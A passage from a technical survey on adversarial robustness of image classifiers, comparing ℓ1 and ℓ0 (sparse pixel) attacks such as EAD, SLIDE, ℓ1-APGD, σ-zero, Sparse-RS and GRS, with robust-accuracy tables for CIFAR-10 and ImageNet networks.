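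Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network against both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. Its robust accuracy was 61.1% under the union of the two attacks and 58.0% under mixtures of them. This small difference is consistent with a network that is close to linear near its inputs, although a better attack might widen it.

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) argue for a trade-off between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ using two classes that lie on spheres with the same centre. The boundary equally far from both classes in ℓ2 is the sphere midway between them. The equivalent ℓ∞ boundary passes very close to parts of the inner sphere, because an ℓ∞ ball is a cube whose corners reach the outer sphere while the cube is still small. With radii of 1 and 3 in 3,072 dimensions, the ℓ∞ boundary comes within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.05 of the inner sphere, whereas the midway sphere stays at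 a distance of 1. They conclude that "no single decision boundary can be optimally robust in all norms".

That conclusion is too strong for this example. The two spheres are so close in ℓ∞ along the diagonals that no boundary can guarantee an ℓ∞ distance of more than 0.018 at every point. The midway sphere achieves this distance, so it is the best possible boundary in both norms when judged by its worst point. The example does show that a boundary chosen for ℓ∞ alone can give up nearly all its ℓ2 robustness without increasing the guaranteed ℓ∞ distance. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell have a stronger case when they reject the claim that a well-known MNIST network "overfits" because it fails under other norms. The network was trained for ℓ∞ robustness, and that is what it learned.

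### From data models to photographs

Tramèr and Boneh write that their distributions are much simpler than real data and are not necessarily evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They suggest that networks are vulnerable because they learn superficial statistics that resemble the weak features in these distributions.

Photographs resemble this model in that they contain many faint cues that together predict the class, and a dense perturbation can override all of them at once. But no single pixel is almost decisive for the label, as x0 is. Neighbouring pixels are also strongly correlated, whereas the model's weak features are independent given the label.

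A more basic difference is that the proof requires a perturbed input from one class to be indistinguishable from a perturbed input from the other, which photographs usually don't allow. For an ℓ∞-perturbed cat to coincide with an ℓ1-perturbed truck at budgets of 8/255 and 12, the original pictures must have an ℓ1 distance of at most 96.4 + 12 = 108.4, an average of nine brightness steps per coordinate. For two ℓ∞-perturbed pictures to coincide, the originals can't differ by more than sixteen steps in any coordinate. Pictures of different things usually differ by far more. If no perturbed pictures from different classes coincide, a classifier that gives each perturbed picture the label of its original is robust under every budget at once, at least on that set of pictures.

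Such a classifier might still be impossible to learn. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that, for any training set size, there is a family of tasks on which every learning algorithm averages below 51% robust accuracy, even though each task has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy and an accurate classifier is easy to learn. In these tasks, one small feature reveals the label, but a perturbation can erase it. The large features survive the perturbation and also determine the label, but through a rule that can't be learned from so few training examples. Although the theorem covers a single perturbation budget, the same obstacle could prevent a network from learning features that are robust under several norms, even where the norms don't conflict in principle.

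Other results are more hopeful. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) shows how to construct provably robust classifiers for data concentrated in a small part of the input space, by modelling the structure of that data. The regions in which its classifier provably keeps its answer are flat-sided shapes instead of ℓ2 balls. They extend far in some directions, so some changes with a large ℓ2 norm still leave the answer the same. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, study a simplified transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They prove that adversarial training can bring its robust error close to zero if the signal in the data is strong enough and the perturbation budget is small relative to that signal. Their guarantee also concerns one norm budget at a time, so it does not establish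 robustness to a union of budgets.

The closest recent counterpart to Tramèr and Boneh's theorem is in *TaFD* (2026), which considers ℓp noise together with colour changes. To a first approximation, the damage from a small ℓp perturbation is proportional to the dual norm of the classifier's gradient, so an ℓp-robust classifier should keep that norm low. A colour-robust classifier should have no gradient in the directions that correspond to colour changes. If it still has to separate the classes by a required margin, it must rely more on the remaining directions, and the paper's theorem gives conditions under which the dual norm then has to rise. This conflict is real but local, and it depends on those conditions. The theorem does not cover ℓ1 against ℓ∞.

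No one has proved that ℓ1 and ℓ∞ robustness must conflict for photographs at the usual perturbation budgets, and the distances between photographs make the kind of conflict Tramèr and Boneh described unlikely. The shortfall they found when training against several attacks, usually five to ten percentage points, could just as well come from limited data, limited network capacity or imperfect training.

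### Missing guarantees and actual weaknesses

Given a classifier's distance in one norm, the norm inequalities give the worst-case distance in another. For the averaging classifier, whose ℓ∞ distance is 0.05, they guarantee an ℓ1 distance of at least 0.05, but the true distance is 153.6. The ℓ∞ distance alone is therefore not enough to call the classifier either robust or fragile in ℓ1.

Two networks tested by Croce and Hein show the difference between lacking a robustness guarantee and having a demonstrated weakness. Both were trained with the same method, which was designed to make ℓ∞ robustness provable. For each network, the verification methods certified none of 1,000 test images at the chosen ℓ1 budget. On the MNIST network, ℓ1 attacks with a budget of 1 produced an error rate of 3.6%. On the network for German traffic signs, ℓ1 attacks with a budget of 3 raised the error rate from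 15.6% on clean images to 87.8%. The attacks demonstrated an ℓ1 weakness only in the traffic-sign network, a difference that the verification results did not show.

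## Attacks that limit the total change

An ℓ1 budget limits the total change to an image, but the attacker can concentrate that change on a few pixels or spread it over all of them. The set of allowed perturbations is harder to search than under an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget, and early attacks often searched it badly. A better attack reduced the ℓ1 robust accuracies of two networks from the published 81% and 60% to 15% and 8%.

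### Why projected gradient descent struggles

At each iteration, PGD takes the step of a given size that would raise the loss most if the loss were linear. Under ℓ1, that step changes only the coordinate with the largest gradient, as the best ℓ1 attack on a linear classifier does. Tramèr and Boneh point out in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that this makes the attack very inefficient. A hundred steps require a hundred gradient computations but can change at most a hundred coordinates.

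The steepest ℓ1 step also doesn't account for the limits on pixel values. A coordinate at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1, so a step that puts the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 12 on a single coordinate always exceeds these limits. They matter much less at the usual ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets, which are far smaller.

Croce and Hein (2021, *Mind the Box*) derived the steepest step that respects both the budget and the allowed pixel range. It pushes the coordinate with the largest gradient to the edge of its range, then the next largest, and so on until the budget is used up. If pixel values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a coordinate can move by one half on average, so a budget of 12 covers about 24.7 coordinates. This step is less sparse than the textbook one, but it still changes under 1% of the coordinates in a CIFAR-10 image, which is too few for fast progress in a hundred iterations.

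### The elastic-net attack

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, did without a fixed budget. Their attack looks for a small perturbation that makes the network choose a target class t, by minimising

$$c\, f(x+\delta,t) + \beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d .$$

The term f measures how far the target class's score is below the highest score among the other classes, and it stops falling once the target's score is higher by a chosen margin. The constant c sets the weight given to fooling the network relative to keeping the perturbation small, and the attack tries nine values of c with 1,000 iterations each. The attack is named after the elastic net, the statistical term for a mixture of ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties. With β = 0, the objective is the same as in an older ℓ2 attack by Carlini and Wagner.

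Ordinary gradient descent handles the ℓ1 penalty poorly because the absolute value has a kink at zero. EAD therefore takes a gradient step on the other two terms and then applies the penalty separately. It resets any coordinate that is now within β of its original value. It moves every other coordinate back towards its original value by β, then clips it to the valid range if necessary. Repeating this removes many small changes and leaves fewer, larger ones.

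On undefended CIFAR-10 networks, EAD's perturbations had an average ℓ1 norm of 6.1, compared with 13.6 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. On ImageNet the averages were 40.9 and 232.2. Both attacks always reached the target class. EAD's perturbations were larger in the other norms, with an average ℓ∞ norm of 0.17 rather than 0.044 on CIFAR-10 and 0.29 rather than 0.03 on ImageNet. An iterated gradient attack did much worse than EAD in ℓ1, averaging 17.5 on CIFAR-10, but it had only ten steps. The comparison with Carlini and Wagner's attack is fairer because that attack had the same number of iterations as EAD.

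Up to 9,000 gradient computations per image are affordable in a test, but adversarial training needs something much cheaper.

### SLIDE

Tramèr and Boneh designed Sparse ℓ1 Descent (SLIDE) for that purpose. It keeps the structure of PGD but changes more coordinates per step. SLIDE selects the coordinates with the largest gradients, typically the top 1%, or 31 coordinates in a CIFAR-10 image. It moves them all by the same amount, each in the direction that raises the loss, but skips any already at the edge of their range that would move past it. Then it projects the result onto the ℓ1 ball.

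When SLIDE updated a suitable fraction of coordinates, it raised the loss of undefended networks far more than PGD with the steepest step. It was also nearly as strong as EAD on a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ attacks. At an ℓ1 budget of about 7.8, the network's robust accuracy was 19.4% under SLIDE and 17.6% under EAD.

SLIDE still depends on useful gradients and can greatly overestimate robustness without them. For an ℓ∞-trained MNIST network at an ℓ1 budget of 10, robust accuracy was 66.9% under SLIDE but 15.0% under the Pointwise Attack, which uses no gradients. All the ℓ1 attacks together reduced it to 12.1%, about the same as for an undefended network.

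The cause is the network's first layer, which learned filters that respond only when a pixel exceeds a threshold of 0.3 or 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of 0, so these filters are inactive there and their gradient is zero. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.3 cannot push a black pixel past the threshold anyway. An ℓ1 attack can, but the gradient does not show which pixel to raise.

SLIDE's results also depend on the fraction of coordinates it moves at each step. Croce and Hein tried five fractions on twelve CIFAR-10 networks and found that the best one varied. For one ℓ∞-trained network at a budget of 12, robust accuracy was 34.0% when SLIDE moved 0.1% of coordinates, 14.2% at the default 1% and 59.4% at 10%. Their own attack lowered it to 8.0%. Testing only the 10% setting would have overestimated the network's robustness sevenfold, even with the right norm and budget.

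### ℓ1-APGD and exact projection

Croce and Hein's attack, ℓ1-APGD, changes both the projection and the steps. SLIDE and a similar attack by Maini and colleagues first project onto the ℓ1 ball and then clip pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, which can leave part of the budget unused. Suppose two coordinates have values 0.9 and 0.5, the budget is 0.5, and a step would raise them by 1.0 and 0.6. Projecting onto the ℓ1 ball subtracts 0.55 from both changes, leaving 0.45 and 0.05. The first coordinate can rise by only 0.1 before reaching 1, so clipping leaves changes of 0.1 and 0.05, a total of less than a third of the budget.

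The exact projection finds the nearest point that satisfies both limits at once. Let u be the point after the step and γᵢ the room that coordinate i has in the direction of uᵢ. The size of its change becomes

$$\max\{0,\ \min\{|u_i-x_i|-\lambda,\ \gamma_i\}\},$$

where λ is zero if the total already fits the budget, and otherwise the value that makes the total equal ε. In the example λ is 0.2, so the changes are 0.1 and 0.4 and use the whole budget. Finding λ requires little more than sorting the coordinates, so the exact projection takes about as long as the approximate one.

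Croce and Hein prove that projecting and then clipping never gives a larger ℓ1 norm than the exact projection, and that it gives a smaller one under mild conditions. In their simulations, the difference was largest for steps that changed fewer than 50 coordinates, as SLIDE's do.

The second change is that ℓ1-APGD adjusts the number of coordinates and the step size as it runs:

1. It begins by moving 20% of the coordinates, or about 614 in a CIFAR-10 image, with a step size equal to the budget.
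2. After every 4% of the iterations, it counts the coordinates changed in the best perturbation so far and moves two thirds of that number in each subsequent step.
3. If this number has fallen by 5% or less since the last check, it divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of a tenth of the budget. Otherwise it restores the original step size and continues from the best perturbation.

The attack searches widely in its early steps and refines a sparse perturbation in its later ones. By the end, it typically moves about 24 coordinates per step at a budget of 12, close to the theoretical value. A further refinement runs the first 30% of the iterations at three times the real budget, the next 30% at twice the real budget, and the rest at the real budget, because good sparse perturbations are easier to approach from outside the allowed ball. Even without this refinement, ℓ1-APGD with 25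 iterations outperformed SLIDE with 100 on the two networks for which Croce and Hein plotted the comparison.

### Earlier defences under ℓ1-AutoAttack

Croce and Hein then built ℓ1-AutoAttack, which has the same four parts as AutoAttack. It runs ℓ1-APGD with two losses, five times each, followed by the ℓ1 version of FAB and a new ℓ1 version of Square Attack. They tested twelve CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images at a budget of 12. The original papers had reported an ℓ1 robust accuracy for five of these networks, two from Maini and colleagues and one each from Madaan and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Xu and Yang.

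| Network | Reported | SLIDE, ten restarts | ℓ1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madaan and colleagues | 55.0% | 55.1% | 51.9% |
| Maini and colleagues, AVG | 54.0% | 52.3% | 46.8% |
| Maini and colleagues, MSD | 53.0% | 51.7% | 46.5% |
| Kim and colleagues | 81.2% | 19.9% | 15.1% |
| Xu and Yang | 59.6% | 13.9% | 7.6% |

The first three networks had trained on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks together. They lost between 3 and 7 points, and the first network's lead over the second grew from 1 point to 5. The other two had trained only for ℓ∞ robustness, and their reported ℓ1 robustness almost disappeared. SLIDE alone would have exposed most of the problem, so the original evaluations must have used much weaker attacks or settings. (Croce and Hein had to retrain Kim and colleagues' network from the published code, so that comparison is less exact than the others.)

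The attacks' results differed most on the network whose layers keep only their strongest activations, which was already well known for misleading gradients. Its accuracy was 79.4% on clean images and 78.9% under FAB, which looks like almost perfect robustness. But accuracy was only 20.2% under Square Attack and 16.9% under the full ensemble.

These scores are still upper bounds on robust accuracy. For four of the twelve networks, five older attacks combined found robust accuracy at most 0.7 points lower than ℓ1-AutoAttack did, though they used more than twice the computation. One of the four was a network that Croce and Hein had trained with ℓ1-APGD, and they suspect it had slightly overfitted to that attack.

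Weak attacks do more damage when they are used for training. When Croce and Hein trained a network against ten-step SLIDE at a budget of 12, it remained highly robust to SLIDE, even on test images, but its robust accuracy under ℓ1-APGD fell to nearly zero after about 4,000 training iterations. Training with ten-step ℓ1-APGD instead gave 60.3% robust accuracy under ℓ1-AutoAttack. Croce and Hein tentatively suggest that SLIDE's perturbations are all about equally sparse, so the network learns to resist only that kind. Tramèr and Boneh had seen the same overfitting and avoided it by choosing SLIDE's fraction at random for each attack.

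### Do ℓ1 attacks need large changes to single coordinates?

ℓ1 attacks tend to produce sparse perturbations, so it is natural to read a low ℓ1 score as a weakness to sparse changes. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (October 2026) tested this in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* by adding a second limit. They kept the ℓ1 budget fixed and capped the change to each coordinate at values from 64/255 down to 2/255. If an attack needs a few large changes, a tight cap should make it fail.

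They ran three attacks (ℓ1-APGD, SLIDE and the minimum-norm attack FMN) on six ordinary networks, giving 18 settings. The main budgets were 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 on ImageNet. An exact projection enforced the budget, the per-coordinate cap and the pixel limits at every step, so an attack that reached a limit on one coordinate could use the rest of its budget on others. For each setting, they looked for the tightest cap at which the attack's success rate (the share of correctly classified images it caused the network to misclassify) was at least 95% of its uncapped value.

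All 18 settings met this criterion at a cap of 32/255 or less. At the selected caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the median reduction in the largest coordinate change was 80%. Results for individual settings varied widely:

| Ordinary network | Attack | Tightest cap meeting the criterion | Success without cap | Success with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ℓ1-APGD | 16/255 | 96.0% | 92.7% |
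| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | SLIDE | 32/255 | 90.8% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | FMN | 2/255 | 92.2% | 89.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ℓ1-APGD | 4/255 | 89.0% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | ℓ1-APGD | 4/255 | 63.5% | 67.3% |

To check that the capped perturbations were not simply smaller in total, Shirian and colleagues reran the uncapped attack on each image with a budget equal to the ℓ1 norm of the successful capped perturbation. For ℓ1-APGD on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the largest change to any coordinate had a median of 0.063 with the cap and 0.306 without it. They also measured the effective support, ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², which equals n when a perturbation changes n coordinates by equal amounts. Its median was 90 with the cap and 37 without it, and on the ImageNet ResNet-50 the medians were 1,770 and 215.

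The attacks replaced a few large changes with a larger number of faint ones, but these usually did not cover most of the picture. An effective support of 90 is about 3% of a CIFAR-10 image's coordinates, and 1,770 is about 1% of an ImageNet image's.

The attack has to account for the cap while it searches. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, ℓ1-APGD had a 92.2% success rate when it ran under a cap of 16/255 from the start, but only 46.7% when its finished perturbations were clipped to that cap. For FMN, the figures were 91.9% and 3.8%. Testing only by clipping finished perturbations would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that these attacks need large changes.

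Even ℓ1-APGD can miss adversarial examples within its budget. On ViT-B/16, the transformer in the last row of the table, its success rate rose from 63.5% without a cap to 78.8% with a cap of 32/255, although every perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, more restarts narrowed a similar gap from 4 points after one run to 2 after five. These misses also weaken the 95% criterion, which compares each attack with its own uncapped result. At the selected cap of 4/255, ℓ1-APGD on the transformer exceeded its uncapped result but reached only 85% of its best success rate at any cap.

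The result for ordinary networks is not very surprising, because they have almost no robustness to small changes spread over the image. In eight of the 18 settings, the selected cap was no larger than the standard ℓ∞ budget for that dataset, so the same perturbations would already count as successes under an ℓ∞ test.

Adversarially trained networks differed more. On Croce and Hein's ℓ1-trained network, ℓ1-APGD met the criterion with a cap of 32/255. On Maini and colleagues' MSD network, both ℓ1-APGD and SLIDE needed 64/255. On two ℓ∞-trained XCiT transformers, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, ℓ1-APGD met it only without a cap. That makes sense, because ℓ∞ training defends against small changes everywhere, so large changes to single coordinates are an easier way to attack.

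But SLIDE met the criterion on the same two networks at 64/255 and 4/255. Part of the disagreement may come from the experiment, because SLIDE's uncapped runs used its original projection and its capped runs used the exact one. The better projection may have made up for some of the loss caused by the cap. Shirian and colleagues therefore do not attribute SLIDE's results to the cap alone.

A low ℓ1 score therefore does not show that a network is weak against sparse changes. Against the ordinary networks, many faint changes worked nearly as well as a few large ones. Against the XCiT networks, ℓ1-APGD needed large changes, but a tester who had run only SLIDE on the ImageNet XCiT network would have concluded that large changes were unnecessary.

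## Attacks that change only a few pixels

Shirian and colleagues found that ℓ1 attacks can often succeed without large changes to single coordinates, so testing for a weakness to sparse changes requires an attack with an ℓ0 budget. Such an attack can change at most k pixels but can give each of them any colour. The earliest ℓ0 attacks picked pixels by saliency, a gradient-based estimate of how much each pixel affects the network's output, or used an evolutionary search to find a single pixel that could change the classification. In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2019) later fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network by changing a median of two pixels.

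### Why the search is hard

There are about 5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, even before choosing their new colours, and finding the smallest ℓ0 perturbation is NP-hard. PGD does not have to choose which pixels to change under the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms because their balls are convex, meaning that every point between two allowed perturbations is also allowed. The ℓ0 ball is not convex. If two perturbations change 20 pixels each and have none in common, their average changes 40. An attack limited to 20 pixels therefore cannot move in a straight line from one to the other and has to swap pixels instead.

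Croce and Hein adapted PGD to this setting with PGD₀, which takes a gradient step on the whole image, keeps the k pixels that contribute most to the change and restores the rest. If the steps are small, the attack tends to restore newly changed pixels and keep those it has already changed a lot, so it rarely revises its early choices. If the steps are large, it may replace many of its chosen pixels at once, based on a gradient that no longer applies after the replacement.

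Large changes are a problem for any attack that relies on gradients. Let m be the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others, so that the attack succeeds once m is negative. If the attacker adds a change v to pixel i, the gradient gᵢ at that pixel predicts that the margin will move by gᵢ·v. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) bounds the error of this prediction:

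$$|\Delta m - g_i\cdot v| \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_i \|v\|_2^2}{2} \;\le\; \frac{3\lambda_i}{2} .$$

Here λᵢ measures how quickly the gradient changes as the pixel's colour changes, and the 3 comes from the three colour channels, each of which can change by at most 1. Increasing the change from 8/255 per channel to the full range from black to white makes the predicted effect 32 times larger, but the bound on the error about 1,000 times larger. Even if an attack changes a pixel's colour gradually, it has to estimate the effect of the full change to decide whether to include that pixel in its budget.

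The bound assumes a smooth network, but ReLU networks are only piecewise smooth, so measurements are more informative. Partway through a search, the correlation between the predicted and true effects of adding a pixel was between 0.10 and 0.28 on nine dense-trained CIFAR-10 networks, and between −0.21 and 0.04 on five ImageNet networks.

### Replacing the count with a smooth function

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025), in *σ-zero*, made the problem suitable for gradient descent by replacing the number of changed coordinates with

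$$\hat\ell_0(\delta) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001 .$$

An unchanged coordinate adds 0 to this sum, a change of 0.01 adds 0.09, and a change of 0.5 adds 0.996. The sum is therefore close to the true count when every change is either zero or large, and it has a gradient everywhere. The attack, σ-zero, then runs as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of a loss plus the smooth count divided by d. The loss is the margin plus 1 while the network classifies the image correctly, and zero once it doesn't. The attack therefore looks for a misclassification first and then reduces the number of changed coordinates.
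2. Scale the gradient so that its largest entry is 1, take a step that lowers the objective, and clip the result to valid pixel values.
3. Reset every coordinate whose change is smaller than a threshold, initially 0.3.
4. Raise the threshold if the network currently misclassifies the image, and lower it otherwise.
5. Repeat, typically 1,000 times with shrinking steps, and return the adversarial example with the fewest changed coordinates.

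Much of the attack's sparsity comes from the threshold. When Cinà and colleagues ran the attack with the smooth count but no threshold, it left small changes in about 3,000 of the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image.

σ-zero is a minimum-norm attack, so one run gives a whole robustness curve. It counts coordinates, not pixels.

### Searching for locations and colours separately

Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, fix in advance the number of pixels, k, that the attack may change. They write the perturbation as δ = p ⊙ m, where p holds a colour change for every pixel in the image and the mask m is 1 at the k pixels where the change applies and 0 elsewhere. The colour changes are easy to optimise because only the valid pixel range limits them. The binary mask is harder to optimise, so sparse-PGD gives every pixel a continuous score and sets the mask to 1 at the k pixels with the highest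 scores.

In each iteration, the attack changes the colours by the sign of their gradient, as an ℓ∞ attack would. It then raises the scores of pixels whose colour change seems likely to raise the loss, and again selects the k pixels with the highest scores. Small changes in the scores often leave this selection unchanged, so if it stays the same for three iterations and the network still answers correctly, the attack draws new scores at random.

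Sparse-PGD has two variants. The projected variant updates the colours only at the k selected pixels. The unprojected variant updates them everywhere, weighted by score, so a pixel that joins the mask later already has a useful colour. Zhong and Liu say the projected variant is better at refining a perturbation and the unprojected one is better at exploring.

Sparse-RS (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a black-box attack that uses no gradients. It picks k pixels at random and randomly sets each of their colour channels to 0 or 1, which gives eight possible colours. It then swaps some of these pixels for others, also randomly coloured, and runs the network. It keeps the swap if the loss improves and undoes it otherwise. It swaps fewer pixels as the search goes on.

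This simple procedure outperformed every white-box attack in the comparison. With 50 pixels on an ImageNet ResNet-50, it raised the error rate to 95.8%, compared with 81.2% for PGD₀. Such a result would suggest gradient masking for ℓ∞ attacks, but it is a less specific sign of masking under ℓ₀ because it occurred here on a conventionally trained network.

Zhong and Liu combined the two variants of sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS to form sparse-AutoAttack (sAA). The attacks run in sequence, as in AutoAttack, with 10,000 iterations each.

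### Using the gradient only for proposals

Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), which *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduces, exchanges pixels as Sparse-RS does but lets the gradient influence which ones. One step works like this:

1. For each pixel outside the current set, find the extreme colour that the gradient favours and the drop in margin it predicts for that colour.
2. For each pixel in the set, estimate how much its current change contributes to lowering the margin.
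3. Draw some pixels to add, favouring those with a large predicted drop, and the same number to remove, favouring those that contribute little. Skip any pixel already proposed since the last accepted exchange.
4. Run the network on the new image. Keep the exchange only if the loss has really improved.

For example, suppose a pixel has red 0.2, green 0.7 and blue 0.5, and the margin's gradient with respect to those values is −0.5, 0.1 and −0.2. The colour predicted to lower the margin most has red and blue at 1 and green at 0. The predicted drop in the margin is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.57.

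A temperature T controls how strongly GRS follows these predictions. GRS standardises the scores to z, with mean 0 and variance 1, and draws pixels with probability proportional to exp(z/T). A pixel scoring three standard deviations above the mean is about twice as likely to be drawn as an average one for additions, where T is 4, and about 20 times as likely for removals, where T is 1.

The two temperatures reflect how reliable the predictions were. On the four ℓ∞-trained ImageNet networks, the predicted benefit of adding a pixel had a rank correlation of only 0.06 to 0.12 with the true benefit, whereas the correlation was 0.63 to 0.65 for the estimated contribution of a pixel already in the set. Adding the pixels that looked most promising could even weaken the attack. On one of these networks, the top 0.1% of candidates were predicted to change the margin by −0.074 on average, but their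 true average effect was +0.020.

Checking the true loss before accepting an exchange matters most. When GRS accepted every candidate, as sparse-PGD does, the attack was weaker, and robust accuracy on five CIFAR-10 test configurations was 11.5 to 29.2 points higher. A simplified model shows why. Suppose that 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful and that an attack succeeds once its 20 pixels include ten of them. If the gradient carries no information, an attack that accepts everything succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps, while an attack that exchanges one random pixel at a time and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps.

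GRS matched or beat sAA, or came within one percentage point of it, in 17 of the 18 main comparisons, and was significantly stronger in eight. It also ran 3.7 to 5.0 times faster than the three members of sAA run in full. Each attack still broke CIFAR-10 images that the other missed (455 for GRS and 263 for sAA, over all configurations), so running both gives the lowest known robust accuracy.

### Sparse weaknesses in public models

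Cinà and colleagues argue that ℓ0 attacks can reveal weaknesses that ℓ2 and ℓ∞ tests do not test, because they find the few input values on which a network's answer depends most. They ran their ℓ0 attack, σ-zero, on public models, most of them from RobustBench. The reported success rates include images that a network gets wrong without any attack, so subtracting a success rate from 100% gives the network's robust accuracy.

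| CIFAR-10 network | Trained against | Median coordinates changed | Robust accuracy, 24 coordinates | Robust accuracy, 50 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | ℓ∞ | 11 | 23.5% | 4.6% |
| Augustin and colleagues | ℓ2 | 15 | 25.4% | 2.5% |
| Croce and Hein | ℓ1 | 32 | 61.4% | 27.0% |
| Jiang and colleagues | ℓ1 | 20 | 44.6% | 17.1% |

The first network has 59.53% robust accuracy at the standard ℓ∞ budget in the AutoAttack example. Changing 24 of its 3,072 input values, under 1%, cuts its robust accuracy to less than half that figure, and an ℓ∞ test would never have tried most of these changes. Earlier attacks had also made the network look more robust than it is. The minimum-norm attack FMN needed to change a median of 26 input values, while σ-zero needed to change only 11.

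These figures would be quite different if the budget counted pixels. Croce and colleagues call the two versions of the threat model "not directly comparable", and their own results with Sparse-RS at k = 24 show how far apart they can be:

| CIFAR-10 network | Robust accuracy, 24 coordinates | Robust accuracy, 24 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2-trained | 36.6% | 14.3% |
| ℓ1-trained | 61.7% | 19.0% |

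The ℓ1-trained network leads by 25 points in one test and by less than five in the other. Its training budget probably explains much of this difference. An ℓ1 budget of 12 is enough to push about 24 typical coordinates to the edge of their range, which is almost exactly the attack in the first column. Changing 24 whole pixels can require three times that budget.

The most extensive recent results for attacks limited to a set number of pixels come from the GRS experiments, which used 1,000 or 2,000 test images per CIFAR-10 network. The table gives robust accuracy when the attacker may change 20 of the 1,024 pixels, about 2% of the image.

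| CIFAR-10 network | Trained against | sAA | GRS | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, ResNet-18 | ℓ∞ | 6.3% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| Sehwag and colleagues, ResNet-18 | ℓ∞ | 7.6% | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| Cui and colleagues, WideResNet-28-10 | ℓ∞ | 5.6% | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| Wang and colleagues, WideResNet-28-10 | ℓ∞ | 5.2% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| Debenedetti and colleagues, XCiT-S12 | ℓ∞ | 8.9% | 8.5% | 7.4% |
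| Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, ResNet-18 | ℓ2 | 7.5% | 7.9% | 6.4% |
| Sehwag and colleagues, ResNet-18 | ℓ2 | 4.7% | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| Wang and colleagues, WideResNet-28-10 | ℓ2 | 9.0% | 7.5% | 6.2% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, WideResNet-28-10 | ℓ2 | 13.7% | 11.8% | 11.1% |

The five ℓ∞-trained networks keep 3.1% to 8.5% robust accuracy under GRS, and the four ℓ2-trained ones keep 6.4% to 11.8%. ℓ2 training tends to help a little more, which makes sense because its budget allows much larger changes to single pixels, but the advantage is not consistent. Wang and colleagues' ℓ2-trained network keeps more than twice the robust accuracy of their ℓ∞-trained one, while Sehwag and colleagues' two networks are about equal after both attacks.

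Zhong and Liu also tested two ℓ1-trained networks at 20 pixels, which scored 16.9% and 16.8% under sAA, better than any of the nine above. They suggest that ℓ1 training helps because ℓ1 attacks also produce fairly sparse perturbations.

σ-zero did poorly in the pixel test. On the nine networks in the table, it left robust accuracies of 19% to 37%. In its own study, it had beaten sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS in 17 of 18 configurations. The two findings are compatible. Cinà and colleagues counted coordinates and allowed only 1,000 iterations, which suits an attack that is economical with coordinates and makes fast progress. A pixel budget allows changes to all three channels of a pixel for the price of one, and σ-zero does not take advantage of that.

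### How much dense training helps

With so little accuracy left at 20 pixels, dense training may look useless against sparse attacks. An ordinary network, however, fails much sooner. An earlier variant of GRS, about equally strong on CIFAR-10, gave these robust accuracies at smaller and larger budgets:

| Pixels changed | Ordinary ResNet-18 | Gowal and colleagues, ℓ∞ | Sehwag and colleagues, ℓ2 |
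|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.8% | – | – |
| 5 | 5.8% | 45.2% | 59.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 22.5% | 32.1% |
| 20 | – | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| 30 | – | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Changing ten pixels makes the ordinary network misclassify almost every image, while the two dense-trained networks keep 22.5% and 32.1% accuracy. An attacker has to change three to four times as many pixels to bring the ℓ∞-trained network down to the same accuracy as the ordinary one. This is a real improvement, although neither dense-trained network was trained to resist attacks that change only a few pixels.

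In 2019, Croce and Hein concluded that ℓ∞ training does not help against sparse attacks. This holds on MNIST, where the ℓ∞-trained network had 0.0% accuracy and the ordinary one 3.6% under the strongest 15-pixel attack on each. But their results suggest a small benefit on CIFAR-10, where the ℓ∞-trained network had 10.8% accuracy under 10-pixel attacks and the ordinary one 2.2%.

The benefit is also hard to find among convolutional networks on ImageNet, where images have 50,176 pixels and a budget of 50 covers only 0.1% of them. GRS gave the following robust accuracies on 1,000 validation images:

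| ImageNet network | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 17.2% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Salman and colleagues, ResNet-18, ℓ∞ | 10.5% | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| Salman and colleagues, ResNet-50, ℓ∞ | 20.3% | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| Wong and colleagues, ResNet-50, ℓ∞ | 16.9% | 6.7% | 3.4% |
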